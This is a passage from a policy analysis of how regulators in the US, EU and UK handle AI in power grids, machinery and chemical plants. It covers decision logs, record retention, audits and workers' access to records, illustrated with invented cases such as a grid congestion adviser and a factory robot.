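FERC's staff recommend that traders regularly test their AI's strategies on past market data and audit the results. They also recommend keeping the prompts and instructions used to train the AI, which may count as trade data that some sellers must keep for five years. These are only recommendations, but Baker Botts expects that ignoring them could count against a company in an investigation. Companies have another reason to follow them because the outside market monitors described earlier already watch their trades, although no equivalent body watches control rooms.

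### State commissions are making lists

NERC's standards don't cover local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes and most businesses. In the United States, state utility commissions oversee those lines, and three states have begun to ask how utilities use AI. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) calls Arizona's inquiry the first of its kind in any state and advises utilities everywhere to start documenting their AI now.

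The Arizona inquiry began on 24 March 2026. Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) asks electric and gas utilities and the larger water companies about AI in forecasting, planning, storm response and equipment purchases. It also announces a workshop before the end of the year, which Mondaq expected in October. EEPower says the commission is "directing" utilities to answer, but the commission's announcement only "requests" it, so a utility with an embarrassing system may choose not to respond.

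On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission went further and ordered utilities to report on their AI every six months, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The reports must cover how the utilities use AI and what type it is, such as machine learning or generative AI. Officials gave facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as examples of growing use, and named misconfigured models and fabricated information among the risks. The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

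The utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which made them due around 16 November. The utility National Grid promised to provide "the inventory requested", but the press does not seem to have covered what any utility filed. Because the utilities describe their own systems, the exercise is closer to a self-reported inventory than to the audit of gas, water and electric utilities that Walton (2026) describes in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

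In Connecticut, the attorney general and the state's consumer advocate petitioned the utilities regulator in October 2026 for a similar review. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that they cited statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, the petitioners want details of each AI system, including how closely people oversee it and which rules govern it, and information on outside vendors. By asking about human oversight, Connecticut has come closer than the other two states to asking who really makes the decisions. But the regulator could still narrow the petition or turn it down.

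All three efforts would produce an inventory. For the congestion adviser, the entry might read "ADV-02, version 3.2.1, advisory mode, control room, in use since March". A regulator could learn from this that the adviser exists and who made it, but not that it hid the switch at Eastgate, that the operator took 11 seconds or that the model had the wrong share for Northmoor. The version number might also be out of date, since a company that retrains its model three times a year will change it once or twice between reports.

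An inventory is still a necessary first step. If a supplier discovers a fault in one version of its software, the regulator can see which utilities use that version and which of them let AI act without approval, and can send its few inspectors to those first. New York could make its reports much more useful by adding counts of overrides and a few replayed decisions.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a dispatch adviser?

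The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the duties that the American rules lack. It requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, including some in energy networks. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. If Northmoor were in the EU, the cut on 12 November 2026 would have fallen under the original timetable and now escapes it. (The article numbers below refer to the 2024 text, so a company should check them against the amended version.)

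An AI system in an energy network counts as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or heating. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory recitals describe safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Their examples are a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a data centre.

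Lawmakers wrote these definitions with equipment like alarms in mind, and they fit grid software awkwardly. The table applies them to four systems.

| AI system | What a failure could do | Is it probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of tomorrow's demand | The company buys too much or too little reserve, with hours to correct it | No |
| Adviser that picks the cheapest generators | Power costs more, while other systems keep lines within their limits | Probably not |
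| Congestion adviser for Line 7 | An overloaded line stays overloaded unless the operator or a relay acts | Unclear |
| Closed-loop system that disconnects customers to stop a collapse | A blackout spreads | Almost certainly |

The second and third systems could both be called "dispatch advisers". The argument for covering the one on Line 7 is that its main purpose is to keep a line from overheating. A hot line can sag into a tree and cut off customers' power, as happened at FirstEnergy. However, the adviser can't control the line. An operator and a protection relay stand between its advice and any damage, so it arguably doesn't protect anything "directly".

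The supplier could also argue that the system is exempt under Article 6. The article exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment and doesn't materially influence the decision. Advisory mode is supposed to work this way. But if operators accept 99% of the advice without checking it, often within seconds, the AI influences the decisions a great deal. The decision log could therefore be the best evidence of whether the exemption applies and whether the law requires a log.

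The supplier makes this classification first, based partly on the purpose it states in its own documents. A supplier that wants to avoid the duties could describe the same software as a tool for reducing wasted wind power. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 to help with borderline cases. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, which would have to apply the wording of the Act.

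A company would be safer treating the Line 7 adviser as high-risk. The extra cost is modest if the company already keeps a proper log, while the fine for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### What the EU duties would add

If the Act covers the adviser, the main duties fall on the AI supplier, which the Act calls the provider, and the grid company, which it calls the deployer.

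| Subject | Articles | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 12 | The supplier builds the system to record relevant events automatically |
| Human oversight | 14 and 26 | The supplier makes oversight possible, and the grid company assigns competent people with authority and support |
| Retention | 19 and 26 | Each keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Certification | 43 | The supplier assesses its own system |
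| Serious incidents | 73 | The supplier reports to the authorities, usually within 15 days |
| Access | 21 and 74 | Authorities can demand logs and documents |

The Act requires logged events to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it lists the required contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must also show who checked the result. The supplier of a system that advises grid operators could record inputs and outputs, leave out the alternatives that the operator saw, and still reasonably argue that it had complied. The European logging standard now in preparation may fill some of this gap.

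The oversight duty comes closer to meeting the four conditions for a human-authoritative decision. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires them to be aware of automation bias. These requirements cover authority, information and means in some form, but not time. A regulator could still argue that an operator with 20 seconds to assess a complicated plan lacks the "support" that Article 26 requires.

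Self-assessment is the weakest part. The supplier checks its own product against the Act, declares that it complies and puts it on the market, and no outside body has to examine it. The assessment takes place before the product is in use, so it can't cover a decision such as the one at Northmoor. The Act also requires monitoring afterwards, but the supplier does that itself.

An outsider becomes involved mainly when something goes wrong. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier has 15 days to report most incidents, ten for a death and two for the disruption of infrastructure. Because engineers reverse nearly every blackout, a supplier might claim that even the Iberian one wasn't "irreversible" and so didn't fall under the two-day deadline, though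 it could still have to report any deaths or serious damage.

Article 73 also prohibits the supplier from altering the system, before telling the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A supplier that released a repaired version 3.2.2 on the night of the accident, and kept no copy of 3.2.1, would risk breaking this rule.

The authorities have a strong right to see records. They can obtain the logs on a reasoned request, along with the technical documents and training data, and they can see the source code if other methods of checking have failed. Most reviewers in this field have less access. But this right doesn't oblige the authorities to carry out inspections, and the Act sets no interval for inspecting a grid company's decisions. Governments may also give the work to an authority that knows product safety well but has little expertise in power grids.

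Many existing systems may avoid the duties for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally covered only after a significant change in its design. Suppliers therefore have some reason to sell before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor.

### Britain and the nuclear regulators

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has chosen guidance over new rules. In its 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector, it asks companies to aim for safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability. The guidance covers governance, risk assessment and staff skills, and Ofgem leaves companies to apply it in proportion to the risk. They must still comply with existing licence conditions and laws, whether or not they use AI.

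Like the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners, Ofgem's approach can adapt quickly and doesn't force a small supplier to treat a chatbot like a control system. But it doesn't fix a retention period, list what logs must contain or name a reviewer. If a company and a reviewer disagreed, Ofgem would therefore have to show that poor AI records broke an older, more general obligation.

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper on AI in 2024, which also creates no new requirements. It asks developers to consider how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. These are a better basis for deciding how strict a review should be than whether a product is called an "adviser". A tool that summarises maintenance manuals would then need far less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor's cooling.

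The greater contrast is in the oversight surrounding the paperwork. A nuclear operator has to satisfy the regulator that important equipment is safe before using it, so the burden of proof is on the company. The NRC also stations its own inspectors at every operating US nuclear plant, where they can ask about a strange decision the next morning. Putting an inspector in every grid control room would cost too much, but a country with a single system operator could afford it.

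### The logs disappear before the auditor arrives

The three-year gap between audits matters more because the minimum retention periods for many records are much shorter. In recent versions of TOP-001, companies must keep operator logs and voice recordings for 90 days, and proof of the half-hourly assessments for a rolling 30 days. They must keep much of the other evidence for the current calendar year and the one before. CIP-007 requires companies to keep security logs for at least 90 days.

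Suppose the regional body last audited the company in June 2026. The next audit could then be as late as June 2029. The table shows when the company could delete each kind of record dated 12 November 2026. The EU row assumes the postponed duties had already applied.

| Record | Minimum period | Company may delete it after | Left in June 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the half-hourly assessments | 30 days | 12 December 2026 | No |
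| Operator logs and voice recordings | 90 days | 10 February 2027 | No |
| Security event logs | 90 days | 10 February 2027 | No |
| AI logs under the EU AI Act | Six months | 12 May 2027 | No |
| Much of the other TOP-001 evidence | This calendar year and the last | 31 December 2027 | No |
| Trade data, perhaps including AI prompts | Five years | 12 November 2031 | Yes |

An auditor in 2029 might therefore be able to read the instructions that the company's traders gave their AI in 2026, but not what the operator said on the phone while Line 7 was overloaded. The decision log isn't in the American rows because no NERC standard mentions it. The company has to keep the log for 90 days if it counts as an operator log, but otherwise may not have to keep it at all.

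The congestion adviser runs every five minutes and makes about 315,000 entries in three years. If the company deletes each entry after 90 days, about 26,000 (8%) are left when the auditor arrives. If it keeps them for six months, about 53,000 (17%) are left. With 90-day retention, the remaining entries also aren't a fair sample, because regional bodies typically announce a scheduled audit about 90 days ahead. Unless the company stops deleting when the notice comes, every remaining entry was made after the control room knew an auditor was coming.

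NERC has partly anticipated this. Its standards let an auditor ask for other evidence that the company complied throughout the period since the last audit, and a regional body can order a company to keep particular records for longer. Many companies surely keep more than the minimum for this reason. The arrangement works reasonably well for checking whether certified operators staffed the desk, because old rosters and certificates can show that, but no other document can show which options were on a screen for 11 seconds in 2026 if the original record is gone.

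Short retention does less harm after a blackout, because everyone knows immediately that the records matter. Even so, it took 78 days for all the parties to supply data on the Iberian blackout, which would have left only 12 days before records kept for 90 days began to be deleted. Short retention does more harm when nobody notices a fault at the time. If the supplier discovers in late 2027 that version 3.2.1 had the wrong share for Northmoor, either the 90-day or the six-month minimum would already have allowed the company to delete every 2026 entry that relied on it.

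Storage costs are a poor reason not to keep decision logs. If each entry includes a 50-megabyte snapshot of the network, a year of entries takes about 5.3 terabytes and three years take 16, which fits on one large hard drive. Regulators could require companies to keep each log, and every model version it refers to, until the audit covering that period has closed. In Europe, where no such audit exists, regulators would first have to choose an interval.

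Security and privacy are more serious objections. An attacker could learn more about the grid from a three-year archive than from a three-month one, and operators may reasonably dislike having years of their phone calls on file. A company could move entries more than six months old to a computer with no outside connection. It could also delete most voice recordings on the present schedule, keeping only those made around the time of large cuts, overrides and near misses.

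## How machinery and chemical-plant regulators have assigned responsibility and review

From January 2027, some factory machines sold in the EU will have to record their safety software's decisions, but the EU rule gives only national authorities a right to request those records. No NERC standard requires control rooms to keep such a record. US chemical plants have to audit their own procedures every three years, but the rules that require these audits don't require a record of an AI's decisions.

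### A robot that misses a person

In this invented example, a robot arm stacks boxes on pallets in a factory. A camera watches the floor around it, and several times a second a learned model estimates the probability that someone is within the arm's reach. The arm stops if the estimate is 0.50 or higher. On 9 March 2027, a technician opens the gate to free a jammed box and crouches behind a half-full pallet. The model's estimate is 0.42, so the arm keeps moving and breaks her shoulder.

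Most robot cells have a fence or a light beam that stops the arm without any AI. In this cell, the gate switch only records when the gate opens, because the company wanted people to be able to walk in without halting production. The maker sold the cell in late January 2027 and installed version 5.1 of the detection software on 1 February. The model was trained on a large set of images before that date and doesn't continue learning during use.

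### Outside assessment before sale

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

For most machines, the maker assesses its own product, declares that it complies and adds the CE mark. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which an outside body must take part in the assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and machines with such a system built in. The EU added these two partly because people find these systems hard to understand and because their behaviour depends on data.

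The outside body, called a notified body, can examine the design, check each machine, or approve and monitor the maker's quality system. The maker hires the body and pays its fees, much as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. A body that refuses a certificate must tell the authority that supervises it and warn other bodies that do similar work, so a maker can't easily take a rejected robot to a more lenient body.

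It is unclear whether a model that has stopped learning counts as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells safety assessments and would gain from a wider reading, argues that it does, because the model learned its behaviour at some point. Intertek probably has the better argument. The maker could reply that the Regulation's introduction exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", but the exempt software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which describes a hand-written rule much better than a model trained on images.

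The maker may need to hire a notified body, which is an outside assessor, even if Intertek is wrong. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their makers can assess themselves only if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. If no such standard covers learned models, the maker has to hire a notified body.

### What the machine must record

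The Regulation requires two records. The first is a log of interventions and of all safety software versions installed after the sale. It must be kept for five years after each installation, which for version 5.1 means until 1 February 2032. The second record contains data on the safety-related decisions themselves, and the machine must store it for one year. The data on the technician's accident could therefore be deleted after 9 March 2028, although EU product liability law generally gives her three years to sue the maker.

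Only machines with self-evolving behaviour must record decision data, so the dispute over whether that includes models that have stopped learning matters more for record-keeping than for outside assessment. If the maker won that dispute, the robot would have to record that version 5.1 was installed, but not that the model gave the technician a score of 0.42.

The text doesn't list what the decision data must include, so the maker could record only "no person detected" and argue that it had complied. A reviewer would want the image, the score, the threshold and any command to stop.

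The Regulation doesn't say who must hold the data. The duty concerns how the maker designs the control system, so the data may be on a computer in the factory or on the maker's servers. An employer that only uses the robot isn't one of the "economic operators" with duties under the Regulation, so if its staff wipe the computer while repairing the robot, they may break a national law but probably not the Regulation.

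A national authority can ask for either record if it gives reasons. The records serve "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the Regulation's safety requirements, not to establish who was to blame for an accident. In practice, the two questions overlap. The Regulation requires protective devices to keep people from reaching moving parts, so an authority would have to find out why this one failed.

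### Could the technician or her safety representative see the records?

The Regulation gives neither of them a right to see the records. They could complain to the national authority, which could then request the data, but the authority wouldn't have to show them what it received. It must also keep trade secrets confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest.

The technician has better chances under other laws. A new EU directive on product liability covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence once she shows that her claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. She could also use data protection law to ask for the camera's image of her. Her lawyer should write to the maker and the employer within weeks, before anyone deletes the data.

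A safety representative has no lawsuit through which to obtain records, but EU workplace law gives representatives access to risk assessments, accident reports, and information from protective measures. A representative could argue that this last category includes a detector's log, but an employer could reply that it covers only summaries and test results.

The maker might also cite the word "exclusively" and refuse to release the data for any other purpose. That restriction gives workers some protection, since a manager could otherwise use data from a camera that detects people to track how long each of them spent at the machine. But it would be perverse if the restriction stopped an injured worker from learning why the robot hit her.

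National governments could fix this without changing EU law. The Regulation lets them set rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as the rules don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation. A country could require employers to copy the data after every injury and show it to the injured worker and one safety representative. The robot already has to record this data, so the rule wouldn't require a redesign.

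### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

The AI Act originally applied its high-risk rules directly to safety components in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ended this in July 2026 by moving machinery to a different list of product laws, for which very little of the Act applies directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. (The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that this part of the amendments also applies in Northern Ireland, although the rest does not.)

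The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments clarify that a component can count as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. The technician's detector meets that test. Software that only chooses the arm's fastest route does not, but it could still qualify under another part of the definition if its failure would endanger people.

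Machine makers argued that they would have to follow both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act for the same robot. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French workplace-insurance organisation EUROGIP, explains that a maker should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the complete machine. Some of the duplication was real, since both laws required logs, with different minimum periods, and a notified body needed a separate designation to carry out assessments under the AI Act.

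But the argument overstates the problem. The AI Act already let makers build its requirements into their existing risk and quality systems, and a maker could have met both minimum periods for keeping logs by keeping all of them for a year. The introduction to the European Union's own amendments describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law "without duplicating them". The Commission now has to put most of the same requirements into machinery law, so makers will have somewhat less paperwork but will still have to meet most of them.

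Trade unionists argued that the change leaves a gap in the protection of workers. The same amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so those rules wouldn't have covered the robot before then even if machinery had stayed on its original list. Moving machinery to the other list added nothing to this delay, so the dates don't support the simplest version of the claim, in which workers lose the Act's protection until the new machinery requirements arrive.

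The claim is stronger if the Commission misses its deadline. The European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block the new requirements by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. The AI Act's rules would not apply again in the meantime, so the robot would have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements until the blocked requirements were replaced.

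The most lasting gap concerns employers. The Commission must reflect the AI Act's articles on logging, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It isn't required to reflect Article 26, which gives companies that use high-risk AI duties on oversight and logs, and requires employers to tell workers' representatives before they start using such a system. The Commission would struggle to include these duties because it may add only health and safety requirements for the machines themselves. Older EU law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, but it doesn't require them to keep an AI's logs.

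### OSHA's three-yearly audits

Since 1992, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has had a process-safety rule for plants that hold large amounts of particularly dangerous chemicals. These plants must analyse their hazards, write operating procedures, maintain their equipment and review most changes before making them. The rule doesn't guarantee safety. BP's Texas City refinery was already subject to it when the refinery exploded in 2005.

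The employer must certify at least every three years that it has checked whether its procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. The audit team needs at least one person who knows the process. The rule does not require auditors to be independent, so the auditor can be an engineer who works for the plant manager and helped to write the procedures. The employer must document how it responded to each finding and keep the two most recent audit reports.

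This rule gives workers better access to information than the EU's machinery rules do. Employees and their representatives can see the hazard analyses and the other information the rule requires the plant to produce, which on a plain reading includes the audit reports.

Suppose a plant uses an AI to advise operators on how fast to fill a tower, and retrains it three times a year. New versions that change the advice should count as changes to the plant's technology. If every version does, an auditor could expect to find nine reviews on file from the three years since the last audit, and having only two would be a serious failing. But the auditor doesn't have to read the AI's recommendations or ask why an operator accepted one, so the plant could have all nine reviews in order even if its operators approve bad advice every day.

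OSHA's rule requires a plant to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of chemicals. The plant must begin the investigation within 48 hours and can use its own staff. It must keep the report for five years, but the rule has no equivalent requirement for the AI's log.

### EPA's outside audits

EPA has a similar rule, the Risk Management Program, which aims to protect people who live near a plant as well as those who work in it. The program began in 1996, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). It also relies on audits every three years, which a plant can carry out itself.

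In 2024, EPA finalised a rule that added outside audits. If a plant has an accident serious enough to report under the programme, a third party must carry out or lead its next compliance audit. The auditors must understand the type of plant and have training in auditing. They also have to meet several conditions on independence:

- They may not benefit financially from the result, apart from their fee.
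- They may not have done design, construction or consulting work for the company in the previous two years, other than third-party audits.
- For two years afterwards, they may not sell the company other services or take a job there.
- They must sign a statement about conflicts of interest.

These conditions keep an auditor from softening a report in the hope of being hired soon afterwards. They do much less to protect her from financial pressure, since the plant still chooses her and can hire someone else after its next accident. The Gujarat trial suggests that this is a serious weakness. The rule does require the auditor to summarise any significant changes between the draft and final reports, which makes it harder for a plant to have findings quietly removed. The company's board of directors must also receive the report.

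No plant has yet had to hire an auditor under this rule. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, EPA first required outside audits in 2017, with compliance dates in 2021 or 2022, but rescinded the requirement in 2019. The 2024 version gives plants until 10 May 2027 to comply. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed changing the rule again in February 2026. According to National Law Review, EPA could either abolish the requirement or limit it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years. The limited requirement would have looser or different terms on independence and would end after ten years.

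Comments on the proposal had closed by August 2026, when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) forecast a final rule later that year. The May 2027 deadline stands until a final rule takes effect. EPA's decision may be challenged in court. According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), every recent version of the rule has led to major lawsuits, most of which are still pending but dormant.

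EPA argues that the older rules were working, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This 45% fall is some evidence that most plants don't need new duties. It is much weaker evidence about the plants that still have accidents, which are the ones the audits target. At the 2023 accident rate, the 2024 rule would lead to roughly 80 outside audits a year at most, which is a modest burden for an entire industry.

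The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* opposes the change. Its author recalls an EPA official repeatedly asking for proof that the 2024 rule should stay, and replies that the agency's own staff had already made that case. No audits have taken place under the rule, so neither side can cite results from them. EPA uses outside audits in some settlements with companies that have broken its rules, and comparing accidents at those plants before and after the audits would be a useful start.

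The proposal would also scale back the 2024 rule's provisions on consulting employees and on their authority to stop work, according to Holland & Knight. A plant would still need a written plan for employee participation and an annual notice. Consultation and stop-work authority matter for AI because an operator may be the first to notice that the software's advice has become worse, and she needs a way to act before the next audit.

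### Who could read the robot's record?

If the same accident happened in an American factory, neither of these chemical rules would apply, because the robot cell contains no dangerous chemicals. OSHA's general machine-guarding rules would apply, but they don't require an outside body to approve the detector before sale, nor do they require the robot to record its decisions.

| Record | Under EU rules | Under US rules |
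|---|---|---|
| Detector's score and decision | The machine keeps data for one year if the model counts as self-evolving; a national authority can request it | Exists only if the maker or employer chose to keep it; OSHA or a court can demand it |
| Software versions | The machine keeps a log for five years; a national authority can request it | As above |
| Design and test documents | The maker keeps them for at least ten years; a national authority can request them | The maker holds them; a court can demand them |
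| Injury record | The employer holds it; representatives can see accident reports, with details set by national law | The employer keeps it for five years; the technician, her representative and OSHA can see at least part of it |

An American employer has to report the injury to OSHA within 24 hours if the technician is admitted to hospital for treatment. OSHA can then inspect the cell and subpoena whatever data exist. State law usually prevents her from suing her employer because she receives workers' compensation. She can still sue the robot's maker, and her lawyer can demand its records.

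In Europe, the data should exist, but the technician may have to go to court to see them. In the United States, a court has broad powers to make the maker hand over its data, but the maker may have no record of the 0.42 score.

### Certifying a product and reviewing its decisions

A notified body certifies the detector before it is sold by judging whether its design is safe enough. Somebody still has to review what the detector decided on particular days in a particular factory, because even a good detector can make a bad decision, and it can get worse after it is sold.

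Suppose people enter the cell 40 times a shift, with three shifts a day and 250 working days a year, for a total of 30,000 entries a year. If the detector misses one person in 10,000, it will miss about three a year, though most of them will be out of the arm's way. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a single miss. The trials would also have to resemble conditions in the factory, including people who crouch behind pallets.

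In October, the factory gives its staff dark winter jackets, and the miss rate rises to one in 1,000. The detector now misses people at a rate of 30 a year, but the certificate is still valid. The Regulation requires a new assessment if somebody changes the robot in a way the maker didn't plan and the change creates a danger that calls for significant new protection, but nobody has changed the robot here. A national authority can order the maker to fix or recall a dangerous product, but it needs a reason to suspect a danger, and a miss that hurts nobody is unlikely to provide that reason.

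The EU's machinery rules mostly require certification before sale. Some checks continue afterwards, as when a notified body monitors a manufacturer's quality system, but these monitor how the company designs and builds robots. The American chemical rules are closer to review in use because auditors examine a working plant. But the auditors mostly examine its procedures, and look closely at individual decisions only after an accident or near miss.

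Reviewing the detector would take little work. Software could compare the gate switch with the detector's record and list every time the gate opened but the model detected nobody. Over a year at the higher miss rate, the list might contain 30 real misses and 200 cases in which someone opened the gate without going in. At 15 seconds an image, a person could check all 230 in about an hour. The one-year record would be long enough for an annual check if it included the images, but neither the EU nor the US rules require such a check.
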